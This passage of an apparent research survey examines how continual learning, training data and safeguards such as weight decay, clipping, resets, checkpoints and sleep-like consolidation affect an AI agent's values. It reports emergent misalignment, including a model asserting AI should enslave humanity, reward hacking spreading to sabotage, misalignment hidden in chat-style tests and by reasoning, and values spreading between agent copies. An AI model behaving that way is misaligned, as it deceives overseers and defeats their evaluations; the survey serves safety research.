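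Similar training changes behaviour unrelated to programming. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* describes training four models on example solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then testing traits such as power-seeking and acceptance of correction. Scores moved by about 5 percentage points on average and by as much as 26. They improved in 28 of 60 comparisons and got worse in 30.

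Of the language-model results, this is the one that weight growth could most plausibly explain, because the training data didn't favour any particular values. But the experiment compared training methods and did not test weight growth. A simpler explanation is interference, in which the model uses some of the same weights for coding and for value judgements, so improving one disturbs the other. The amount a model had changed internally also did not reliably predict its behaviour. Its internal signals kept moving away from their starting point throughout training, even while some traits, such as the tendency to agree with users, partly returned to their earlier level.

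### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, the model asserted that AI should enslave humanity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which reviews this work, notes that the same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. Only the code's apparent purpose changed, so the weights probably grew by similar amounts in both cases, and growth is unlikely to explain the difference.

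Training on flawed data often produces few misaligned answers. The review cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. The effect also depends on the subject of the training data. Qwen 2.5 models were fairly resistant to insecure code, but training on bad medical advice made one of them misaligned.

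MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a case closer to what might happen to a working agent. Their model learned to cheat to earn rewards during coding tasks and then became misaligned on six other evaluations, including tests of sabotage. Safety training with chat-style questions made it look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent. Composer also learned to exploit a flaw in its rewards, though Cursor reported only local bad habits.

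Jerry Kaplan, who wrote the review, also trained two open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful, from none to all. Harmful advice made the models much more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, while correct advice had far less effect. In an earlier run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score stayed the same because the changes were concentrated in a few of them.

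One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. When it did, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training data was harmful. The same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose if reasoning was turned off. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the drift as real reasoning did. A continually learning agent could therefore pass its usual tests for a long time while its values drifted, then behave differently when someone turned off its reasoning to save money.

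*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the effects of narrow training spread. Narrow training changed a model's internal signals in fairly similar ways for training questions and unrelated test questions. An update that alters one kind of answer therefore pushes other answers in a related direction. Changing the learning schedule did not produce models that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned, which suggests that the size of the updates matters less than their content.

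Changes in the strength of existing features may still contribute to value drift. Kaplan cites work by Galichin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing internal features and does not create new ones. Some features would then gain influence relative to others, as with the database agent whose task value grew faster than its sense of harm. The training data would determine which features gained influence, and total weight size might hardly change.

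It is unclear how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced it with narrow training, but a few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. After the researchers corrected for a confounding property of the data, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Their internal signals swung back and forth whether alignment was improving or declining. The paper suggests that the effect partly reflects superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Even so, an agent whose alignment changed whenever its recent training data changed would be hard to rely on.

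### Tracing values through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during training. At regular intervals, they asked four Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For this stage, the researchers compared two common datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (computer-generated instructions and answers).

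The models' answers came to resemble their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Training on WildChat made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration. Training on Alpaca made neutral answers only 1 point more likely but supportive answers 15 points more likely. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

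The WildChat model was nearly at its most neutral level after 9% of its training. Weights normally keep growing throughout training, so if growth were driving the change, opinions would probably have kept drifting too. Bhatia and colleagues did not track weight norms, so this is only indirect evidence against growth as the cause.

The second stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour some answers over others. Training on two standard datasets changed the stances models expressed very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. Bhatia and colleagues then created pairs of answers with opposite stances and found that the choice of algorithm strongly affected how far the model moved toward the preferred stance. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised the probability of a supportive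 answer by 53 percentage points. PPO, which uses a reward model and penalizes departures from the starting model, left that probability unchanged.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning always shifted the models' values, and the direction depended more on the training recipe than on the model's architecture. Tuning moved early Llama models well away from a human reference but moved Qwen models almost directly towards it.

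### Mirror-image data and the effect of history

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on the effect of training data. They chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and used them to train three models with several combinations of methods.

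The models at the two extremes learned from the same questions but with answers from opposite groups, and they ended up with opposite opinions. Their weights probably grew by similar amounts. If so, growth could not have determined which side a model took, though it could have affected how strongly it leaned that way.

On the questions covered by training, models trained mostly on one group's answers gave those answers more often than they appeared in the data. Having the models reason before answering reduced this amplification. Weight growth could contribute to it by widening the gaps between answers' scores, which makes a model choose its highest-scoring answer more consistently. Liu and colleagues compared data and training methods but not weight sizes, so this idea remains untested.

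A model's history affected how easily its opinions could change again. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers removed an existing lean, however strong it was. DPO on balanced answers barely changed the lean, and correcting an extreme one required data dominated by answers from the other side. With some sequences of training methods, no mixture of answers could restore balance. Switching a drifted agent to balanced data may therefore not be enough to correct it.

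Liu and colleagues also came close to testing whether rescaling can bring old preferences back. They kept the weights from before the final training stage and shrank the change that this stage had made:

W = W_before + α(W_after − W_before)

with α below 1. After two-stage training that had turned a Republican-leaning model into a Democratic-leaning one, shrinking the last change flipped 59% of its Democratic answers back to the Republican position. In the opposite case it flipped 48%. When the final stage had kept the model's original lean, almost no answers flipped. The strength of the latest update relative to the older weights clearly mattered. But this procedure moves the weights back towards their earlier values in direction as well as size, so it doesn't test whether their overall size was responsible.

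### Three other routes to changed values

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists three ways the values of a continually learning language model could change after release. Weight growth is not one of them, though the post says the list may be incomplete.

The first route is uncontrolled generalization. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever job it has, and nobody has chosen the data from that job with the agent's values in mind. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Emergent misalignment makes this route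 more worrying, because a habit learned in one job might spread to unrelated behaviour.

The second is reflection on goals. An agent might notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless and decide that one always comes first. It might also replace many separate values with one simpler principle, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. The agent could end up extending moral concern more widely, or adopting values most people would find appalling. According to the post, researchers disagree about whether agents will question their highest goals at all, since an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worthwhile. If agents do question them, memory makes their conclusions last beyond a single conversation.

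The third is spread between instances, which are copies of the agent running at the same time. If they share memory or weight updates, a value that one copy acquires can reach the others. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at long-term influence would spread most easily, because they give an agent a reason to influence later copies.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that values can pass between models through training. They had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary questions, including mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the political, religious or educational leanings of the models that wrote the answers, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. An agent that learns from other agents' work could pick up their values in this way, even if a filter removed every statement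 of opinion.

Reflection and spread could happen entirely through text stored in memory, without changing any weights. Generalization normally works through weight updates, so weight growth could slow or speed up the influence of a bad job, depending on whether the network has normalization. The post suggests repeating character training during deployment as one safeguard against uncontrolled generalization.

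### A proposed experiment to separate the causes

A proposed experiment would train three kinds of small language model: one without normalization, one with layer normalization, and one with layer normalization whose weight matrices are rescaled to their original norms after every update. All three would need training from scratch, because removing normalization from a finished model would change its behaviour before the experiment began. Weight decay would stay off so that nothing else limited weight growth.

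Each kind of model would then be updated many times on either neutral data, such as mathematics, or value-laden data. The value-laden data would have two versions with the same questions, but with answers that express opposite preferences and are similar in length. At regular intervals, researchers would record the norm of every matrix and test both the model and unchanged copies on a fixed set of paired options, including close choices between usefulness and harm. If the models can reason, researchers should test them with reasoning on and off.

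| Main cause of drift | Neutral data | Value-laden data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight growth | Preferences drift when weights can grow, much less when their norms stay fixed | Drift does not depend on which side the data favours |
| Training data | Little drift in any model | All models drift towards the side the data favours |
| Both together | Some drift when weights can grow | Drift follows the data and is stronger when weights can grow |

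Fixing the norm also keeps the effective learning rate from falling, so a fixed-norm model might drift more just because it learns faster. Researchers could control for this with an extra fixed-norm run that lowers each layer's learning rate to match the effective learning rate of the model with growing weights, as Lyle and colleagues did in their image experiment.

Researchers would then apply the rescaling test described earlier to a drifted model, returning every weight matrix to its original norm. If the old preferences came back, the size of the weights would be the cause of the drift. If none of them did, the cause would be the direction of the weights, meaning the proportions between them. A partial return would suggest that both contributed.

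That conclusion holds only if the rescaling can affect the output. In the standard layout that Gupta and colleagues describe, a normalization layer comes before each attention and feed-forward module and another before the final output. This has different consequences for different weights:

- Shrinking one module's output matrix has an effect, because it reduces that module's share of the running total.
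- Shrinking everything that enters the total by the same factor has no effect, because the next normalization layer cancels it.
- Shrinking the matrices that decide where attention goes makes attention less focused, unless another normalization layer follows them.
- Shrinking the final output matrix makes the model less decisive but keeps its possible next words in the same order, so it can reverse scale drift but not direction drift.

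Researchers should therefore first apply the same rescaling to the original model. If its answers don't change, a failure to restore the drifted model's preferences would not show whether a change in the weights' direction caused the drift. They could also scale up the original model's weight matrices to match the drifted model's norms, again without training. If the original model then showed the new preferences, larger weights alone would be enough to cause them.

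Rescaling may also fail when weights have grown unevenly. If researchers shrank the GPT-J matrix to its original norm after 10,000 MEMIT edits, the absolute values of its weights would add up to only about 3% of their original total. A few enormous weights would still dominate, and most of the others would be far too small. Rescaling could damage the model without restoring anything, so researchers should use versions of the model from before its general ability collapses and check that rescaling preserves that ability.

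Rescaling also can't reveal every effect of earlier weight growth. If growth had slowed learning and left a model with outdated preferences, shrinking the weights afterwards would not update those preferences, because the model still would not have learned what it missed. Only a comparison with the fixed-norm model, whose weights could not grow, could detect that effect.

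## Do limits on weights and periodic resets keep an agent's values stable?

Weight limits and periodic resets often preserve an agent's ability to learn, but no known experiment shows that they keep its values stable. Researchers usually judge these safeguards by accuracy or reward, and an agent can do well on both while its preferences change. Evaluating a safeguard therefore requires checking both whether the agent keeps learning and whether its values change only when new evidence justifies it.

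### Pulling weights toward a fixed point

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each update:

w ← w − ηu − ηλw

Here u is the optimizer's usual step and λ sets the strength of the pull. Language-model developers commonly set λ to 0.1. If the learning rate η is 0.0003, a weight that the data never adjust shrinks by 0.003% per update and halves in about 23,000 updates.

More weight decay than usual can help a model learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the six reasoning tasks, the best decay strength λ was 1.0 for models that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one that had trained on 140. The usual 0.1 had given this longer-trained model its best pretraining score, but the version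 with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning. A λ of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

Weight decay is less suited to keeping evaluations stable, because it shrinks all the weights while training rebuilds only those that recent data use. Suppose the database agent's harm estimate depends on a single weight, and the agent goes for months without a repair that puts records at risk. Training keeps the task-value part at full strength while the harm weight decays. Once the harm weight has lost a fifth of its strength, which takes about 7,400 updates at the settings above, the agent starts to prefer the risky repair. Decay would then have caused direction drift even though the weights weren't growing. Unused weights fade in the same way under Oja's rule, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens to a critic's judgements.

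Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull weights toward their initial values instead. They add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = training loss + λ|w − w₀|²

Here w₀ is the network's initial random weights. They compared this method, called L2 Init, with six others on five series of image-classification tasks. A pull toward zero prevented plasticity loss on two of the series but did poorly on the other three. L2 Init kept the network learning on all five and always ranked in the top three. One likely reason is that the initial weights are varied, whereas a pull toward zero tends to make a layer's signals more alike. Small weights can't be the whole explanation, because two of the strongest competing methods had surprisingly large weights.

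The method worked much worse when Kumar and colleagues pulled the weights toward a new random set at every step instead of toward a fixed target.

L2 Init would erase a neglected judgement about harm by pulling the weights behind it back toward their random initial values. Designers could instead use the weights of an audited version of the agent as w₀, so that neglected judgements drifted back to their audited form. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, similarly pulls weights toward their values at the end of earlier tasks, which helps the network remember those tasks. But a pull toward audited weights would also resist legitimate changes. It might not preserve plasticity either, since Kumar and colleagues' results depend on pulling weights toward values from which the network learns easily.

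### Limits that leave ordinary weights alone

Clipping has no effect on a weight until it reaches a limit. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule after every update:

w ← clip(w, −κs, κs)

Here s is the largest size a weight in the layer could have at the start, and κ is a multiple the designer chooses. A layer whose units have 100 inputs might start with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, so a κ of 3 would let them range from −0.3 to 0.3. A harm weight of 0.2 is within that range, so it would stay at 0.2 however rarely the agent used it.

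In two series of image tasks where only the labels changed, several methods held accuracy steady, but only clipping let it keep rising. Elsayed and colleagues think this is because the other methods keep pulling useful weights away from their learned values. Clipping also helped agents that learned simulated robot tasks with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. On some of these tasks, performance falls when training goes on too long, and clipping largely prevented this.

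The same experiment measured how far PPO's updates moved the agent's policy. The distance grew during training without clipping but stayed small with clipping. This is the closest any experiment on these safeguards comes to testing whether behaviour stays stable, but it compares each policy only with its recent predecessor, and many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. Elsayed and colleagues prove that clipping bounds the total change in a network's output, but the bound is very loose. With κ at 3, a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs could still amplify differences 24-fold, so the bound can't guarantee that a preference based on a gap of 0.1 survives.

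Normalize-and-Project, the method Lyle and colleagues developed, limits the overall size of each layer. The designer puts a normalization layer before every nonlinear step and regularly rescales each weight matrix to its starting norm, ρ:

W ← ρW / |W|

Normalization keeps the agent's evaluations unchanged when the weights are rescaled, and later updates keep their full effect. The exception is a final layer with no normalization after it, where shrinking the weights shrinks all the scores together.

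The method did not hurt performance in ordinary training. A language model with 400 million parameters predicted 45.7% of tokens correctly with it and 44.8% without it, and two image classifiers were about equally accurate either way. Across 57 Atari games, Rainbow did best with the method and a declining learning rate. Rescaling every 1,000 steps worked as well as rescaling at every step. Lyle and colleagues also added the method to networks that already had other protections, such as L2 Init, and trained them on random labels that changed 200 times. Nearly all the protections worked better with the method, and the differences between them shrank.

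### Same size, different preferences

A limit on the size of an agent's weights doesn't restrict their direction. Suppose the database agent multiplies task value by 5 and harm by −5, which gives the weights a norm of about 7.07. It scores the safe repair, B, at 3.0 and the risky repair, A, at 2.5, so it prefers B. Training could change the weights to 7 and −1 without changing the norm. The agent would then prefer A, with a score of 6.5 against 4.2 for B, and engineers who tracked only the norm would not detect the change.

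Kastner and colleagues' method, SingularClip, limits the relative strengths of a weight matrix's channels as well as their size. It uses singular value decomposition to force every channel's strength into the range from 1/c to c. They set c to 2 for image classification and 4 for reinforcement learning. The lower limit is necessary because, with only an upper limit, the weaker channels can still fade until the network hardly learns through them. The clipped matrix is the closest one to the original whose channel strengths all lie within the range.

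SingularClip did better than six alternatives, including resets and Normalize-and-Project, on five series of image tasks. In reinforcement learning with one update per step, adding SingularClip or resets to a SAC agent with layer normalization made it perform worse. Both methods became more useful with more updates per step, and SingularClip beat resets at every update rate.

Limiting proportions can itself change preferences. Suppose one channel carries task value with a strength of 6 and another carries harm with a strength of 4, and the agent scores A at 4.0 and B at 3.6. Clipping at 4 makes the strengths equal and changes the scores to 2.0 and 2.4, so the agent now prefers B. This corrects the agent's preferences if unequal growth had enlarged task value, but it undoes the owners' work if they had deliberately taught the agent that the records mattered less. SingularClip treats both cases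 the same way because it uses only the strengths.

### An adaptable agent can also learn bad values

Keeping an agent adaptable leaves it open to harmful updates as well as useful ones. In a normalized network, weight growth slows both kinds of learning, and Normalize-and-Project prevents that slowdown.

One of Han and colleagues' twelve tasks was safety training, and more weight decay in pretraining again helped. None of the tasks involved training on harmful data, but a model that responds more readily to safety data may well respond more readily to harmful data too.

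Harmful data may even be easier for a model to learn than data that teaches aligned behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on work by Ji and colleagues, who argue that language models tend to revert toward their pretraining because it involved far more data than their alignment. They found that training a model to abandon aligned behaviour consistently produced a lower training loss than teaching it that behaviour. The 2026 paper adds that some examples drive this reversion much more than others, especially those whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's own predictions.

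Screening out examples that differ sharply from what the agent would predict could protect its values in a way that no limit on weight size can. But an automatic screen might also block deliberate corrections from the agent's owners, because these differ sharply from the agent's predictions too.

### Fresh weights and old experience

A reset discards weights to remove problems that have built up in a network. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) periodically replace some or all of an agent's weights with fresh random ones, keep its replay buffer, and resume training. In one experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed badly. A fresh agent that started with the failed agent's stored experience improved rapidly, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the network, where a reset can help.

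They tested resets on three agents. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the Atari scores use a different scale from the others.

| Agent | What a reset replaces | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR (Atari games) | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC (simulated control) | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
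| DrQ (simulated control from images) | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance.

Performance drops after each reset while the agent trains the new weights. On one running task, agents recovered within a few thousand steps because they could relearn from the replay buffer. Emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance.

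An agent may also fail to recover before the next reset. On a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, Kastner and colleagues found that any agent needs about 400,000 steps to earn its first reward. The agent with resets every 200,000 steps never earned any. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested network resets on agents that did not return to a starting position on a schedule, a setting closer to deployment. On a reaching task, resets every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped at first but then kept performance from rising further.

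Whether resetting a critic improves its values depends on why they drifted. In one of Nikishin and colleagues' examples, DrQ's value estimates diverged on a task with a simulated walker, and resets gave the agent another chance to find a stable solution. The error arose during training, so resetting the weights removed it. If the stored data or the reward is at fault, the new critic will learn the same bad judgement again. A reset would not have stopped Cursor's agent, Composer, from issuing broken commands, because it would have relearned the habit under the old scoring.

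Engineers could use this difference to diagnose drift by training several fresh critics on a copy of the agent's buffer and testing them all on the same paired options. If every critic acquires the drifted preference, the data or the reward is probably responsible. If they show the old preference, the cause is more likely something that built up in the original weights. Engineers would need several critics because networks with different random starts can rank close options differently by chance.

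### Resetting part of a network

Resetting only a critic's last layer discards less than a full reset, but it mostly affects evaluation because that layer turns features into scores. After such resets, SPR kept what it had learned about recognizing situations in Atari games but had to relearn how much each action was worth.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides standard code for several gentler methods. One of them, ReDo, resets units whose average activity is below a set fraction of their layer's average. These units contribute little to the output, so resetting them hardly changes the agent's everyday evaluations, but it might change rare ones. Suppose a unit responds only when records are at risk, with a strength of 5, and this happens in one example out of 1,000. Its average activity is 0.005. If the layer's average is 0.5, the unit is at 1% of that average, well below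 the 10% threshold that Kumar and colleagues tried as one of their settings. ReDo would reset the unit, which could erase the agent's only signal that records are at risk.

Another method, shrink and perturb, mixes every weight with a fresh random one:

w ← αw + (1 − α)w_fresh

With α at 0.8, the network keeps 80% of each old weight. Changing every weight at once can disturb all the agent's evaluations, including those that were working well.

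Plasticity injection leaves every evaluation unchanged at the moment of the intervention. It freezes the old final layer and adds a new layer together with a frozen copy of that new layer:

score = old(x) + new(x) − copy(x)

At first the new layer and its copy cancel out, so every score stays the same. As the new layer learns, it can override the old judgements without erasing them. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the difference between the outputs of the new layer and its copy equals the change in each score since the injection, so engineers could monitor it for drift.

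### Avoiding the drop after a reset

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) proposes keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. Each network outputs a candidate action, and the oldest network's critic weights the candidates so that a bad action from a recently reset network is less likely to be chosen. In safe reinforcement learning, where agents are penalized for breaking safety limits, the ensemble outperformed plain resets and avoided their very high penalties during training. A recently reset network's action can still sometimes be chosen, and Maheshwari and colleagues found that sharp drops in performance remained when the ensemble made only one update per step.

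AltNet prevents a newly reset network from acting until it has trained. It uses two networks that share a replay buffer, and one acts while the other learns from that experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and the two swap roles. With one update per step, they swap every 100,000 steps, so each reset network trains for that long before it acts.

AltNet avoided the drops on four simulated control tasks. Its average return over all of training was about 38% higher than SAC's, 12% higher than with plain resets and 6% higher than the ensemble's. AltNet did almost as well when its two networks together were no larger than SAC's single network, so the extra network's size doesn't explain the gain. Performance fell when the researchers cut the buffer from 1 million stored steps to 400,000. It also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, although learning had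 largely levelled off by then. An agent that runs for years might therefore need to keep resetting indefinitely and store a very large amount of old experience.

AltNet also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. It performed nearly twice as well as ordinary PPO over 10 million steps with a simulated four-legged robot. The waiting network learned from the acting network's latest experience, whereas an agent with plain resets had nothing to relearn from.

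Steady reward doesn't show that an agent's values stayed the same through a swap, and Maheshwari and colleagues did not test preferences. The two networks learn from the same experience but start from different random weights, so they may rank options differently where the reward gives little guidance. Before each swap, engineers could test the waiting network on paired options and postpone the swap if its preferences had changed.

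Controlling the weights may make resets unnecessary. In *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) studied CrossQ, an agent that uses batch normalization and whose critic developed much larger weights than SAC's. CrossQ trained stably at ten updates per step when its weight norm was fixed. Across 15 control tasks it rivalled BRO, a more complex agent that relies on resets, though it did worse on two of them. When Kastner and colleagues replaced BRO's resets with SingularClip, BRO performed better than with resets for about the first 800,000 steps. The two versions then performed similarly, perhaps because BRO's last reset comes at step 750,000.

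### Returning to an audited checkpoint

Random weights contain no learned values, so a random reset can't restore values that engineers have approved. Loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of earlier weights, can restore them if engineers tested the agent's preferences when they saved it. The agent then loses everything it has learned since, whether good or bad.

Suppose engineers audit the database agent and save its weights on day 0 and day 15, and plan a reset for day 30. On day 10, the agent learns to repair a new database format. On day 20, a fault in the reward starts to hide lost records, and the agent learns to prefer risky repairs. The buffer holds all the agent's experience, including the faulty rewards.

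| Choice on day 30 | What it discards at once | Likely effect of more training on the same buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights throughout | Every learned judgement | The new skill and the drift both return |
| Fresh last layers | How the agent scores options, but not the features it uses | Both return, probably sooner |
| Fresh idle units | Little, except perhaps some rare judgements | Both remain |
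| Day 15 checkpoint | Everything since day 15, including the drift | The skill remains and the drift returns |
| Day 0 checkpoint | Everything since day 0, including the new skill | Both return |

To keep the drift from returning, engineers must also repair the reward and either delete or rescore the experience from day 20 onwards. The day 15 checkpoint is then the best choice, and the agent can relearn anything useful from the later days using the corrected buffer. Engineers could also shrink the change in weights since the checkpoint instead of fully reversing it, but this would leave some of the drift.

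An audit can approve a checkpoint whose values have drifted, because slow drift is easy to miss. Suppose the agent's preference for the safe repair starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.02 between audits. If each audit compares the agent only with the previous checkpoint and allows changes of up to 0.03, the agent passes every time. By the sixth audit it prefers the risky repair, and engineers have saved that preference in an approved checkpoint. Comparing every version with the day 0 checkpoint as well would reveal the drift at the second audit, when the total change reaches 0.04.

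## Can an offline consolidation phase keep an agent's values stable?

An offline phase can restore an agent's ability to learn and protect its old skills, but no known experiment shows that it keeps values stable. The phase can preserve bad judgements as readily as good ones. Its main benefit for safety may be the pause between learning and release, when developers can test and reject an update.

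Offline consolidation is a phase without new input in which an agent reorganizes what it has learned. Researchers often call it "sleep", but they use the word for four different operations:

- Replay trains the network again on old experience, which it has stored or regenerates.
- Transfer moves recent learning from fast-changing weights into slower ones.
- Downscaling reduces the strength of connections.
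- Retraining teaches the agent material that its developers chose, such as examples of good conduct.

Only downscaling acts directly on weight growth. The other three are forms of training, and they can make weights grow further.

### Downscaling in artificial networks

*Exploring napping paradigm for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes multiplying all weights by a common ratio from letting them decay towards a fixed target. Multiplying by a common ratio can at best reverse scale drift, whereas decay towards a target can correct direction drift or cause it.

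In *Continual learning benefits from multiple sleep mechanisms*, Robinson, Lau and colleagues (2022) combined downscaling with two kinds of replay in a network that learned to classify images in stages. Stronger downscaling protected the earliest tasks better but left the network worse at learning new ones, and an intermediate amount gave the best overall accuracy. The experiment did not test effects on preferences.

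The replay schedule matters as well as the amount. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) tested a network that regularly removed its weakest connections and grew the same number of new ones. When replay happened only in a nightly phase, pruning right after it raised the average score from 84.1 to 87.2, though the scores with pruning varied widely. When replay came in rare bursts, pruning lowered the score from 89.9 to 84.6 because it cut connections before replay had protected them. The best scores, about 91, came from continuous replay with no offline phase, where pruning made almost no difference.

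Rarely used judgements are also at risk when downscaling depends on use. *SPICED* (2025), a system that learns to decode brain recordings from one person after another, periodically weakens its connections:

s ← e^(−t/λ) s

Here, s is a connection's strength, t counts the rounds since its node was last active, and λ sets how slowly connections fade. If λ were 100, one round would remove about 1% from a recently used connection and almost 10% from one idle for ten rounds. This helps the system adapt to new people, but in the database agent, as with weight decay, an unused judgement about harm would fade.

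### Why downscaling might have to happen offline

Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz (2026), in *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?*, make the most precise case for a separate phase. Their learner is a simulated network of 128 points joined by springs. It learns a task by adjusting the springs' stiffness until a pull across one spring produces a chosen tension in another. Stiffness therefore plays the role of a weight. For each spring, they calculate the share of a load across its ends that the spring itself carries:

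f = k / (k + k_env)

Here k is the spring's stiffness and k_env is the stiffness of the network around it. They prove that the effect of a small percentage change in k on any task is limited by f(1 − f). A spring that carries nearly all or almost none of its load can therefore contribute little to new learning.

The shares in a network always add up to the same total, so training can only redistribute them. Two springs with shares of 0.5 each have a combined capacity for learning of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If training moves the shares to 0.95 and 0.05, the capacity falls to 0.095. Multiplying every stiffness by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so only unequal growth can reduce the network's capacity.

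Elmeligy and colleagues trained 50 such networks on three tasks, then on a series of nine new tasks and 14 repeats. Fewer networks learned each successive new task. They then added a repair phase after each task. With the task switched off, random forces shook the network, and each spring's share was estimated from its own stretch. Springs with large shares softened, and those with small shares stiffened.

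Repair raised the average score on new and recent tasks whenever the series included new tasks, but lowered it when every task was familiar. An intermediate amount worked best, as in Robinson and colleagues' experiment, because repair uses no information about earlier tasks and so erodes what the network has learned. Repair based on the springs' measurements worked better than relaxing the springs towards a rest stiffness in 49 of the 50 networks.

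Repair during learning failed because a task stretches the springs that perform it. This makes their shares look larger than they are, so repair softens the springs in use. Shaking without repair did little harm, so it did not cause the failure. Networks could safely strengthen weak springs while learning if they left the softening for the offline phase. Softening during learning and strengthening offline lowered the score in all 50 networks.

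This argument applies only to learners that infer a connection's strength from its activity. *Towards a learning-theoretic analysis of spike-timing dependent plasticity* (2012) uses an offline phase for the same reason, since it estimates a model neuron's total weight from how often the neuron fires in response to unrelated inputs. A program can read an artificial network's weights directly at any time. Normalize-and-Project, for example, rescales weights during ordinary training. Artificial agents therefore don't need to go offline just to control their weight norms.

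### Replay can bring back old learning

In *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for artificial neural networks*, Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019) found that an offline phase recovered older tasks that a network had otherwise forgotten. After ordinary training, they converted the network into a spiking one, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, and let a local learning rule change the weights. In this line of work, the rule strengthens a connection when both units fire and weakens it when only the receiving unit does. The rule can lower weights, but it doesn't hold them to a fixed norm.

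Science News Explores' *Sleep helps AI models learn new things without forgetting old ones* describes a related experiment in which Golden and colleagues (2022) used rewards to train a network to move around a grid, seeking some shapes and avoiding others. The network learned two such tasks well when short periods of exploration alternated with breaks in which it randomly replayed its own earlier internal activity. This is the closest that research on sleep-like replay comes to values, since the network kept two sets of learned attractions and aversions. But Golden and colleagues tested only whether it could still perform both tasks, not how it would trade one outcome against another.

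Replay also works in large language models, even when training doesn't imitate sleep. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports that mixing in old data made learning more stable when Llama-type models were trained on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages.

An offline phase that can restore forgotten tasks might also restore a habit that developers have trained away, such as Composer's broken commands. Deliberately changing an agent's goal causes a similar problem, because old examples still reward the old goal. *Beyond Static Models* notes that alignment methods therefore have to reweight past preferences before reusing them.

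### Two kinds of sleep for language models

Two 2026 papers with almost the same title propose quite different things. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use sleep to help a model reason about text it can no longer see. Their model has a cache that holds recent text exactly, and "fast weights" that hold a compressed record of it. Before emptying a full cache, the model goes over the text N times and updates the fast weights. The basic rule is

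S ← αS + βvkᵀ

Here S is the grid of fast weights, v is the content to store, k acts as its address, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. Each update shrinks what S already holds. If S started at zero, α were always 0.9, and each addition had a norm of at most 1, the norm of S could never exceed 10. The models in the experiments used a refined version of this rule. Their ordinary weights stayed fixed during use.

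In one test, Lee and colleagues showed the model rows of 24 zeros and ones, emptied the cache after each row, and then asked what the first digit would be after a rule had changed the row several times. Models given a single pass did much worse as the rule was applied more times. More passes helped, especially on problems that needed the most reasoning. They also tested the method on following links through a graph and on math word problems, but not on preferences.

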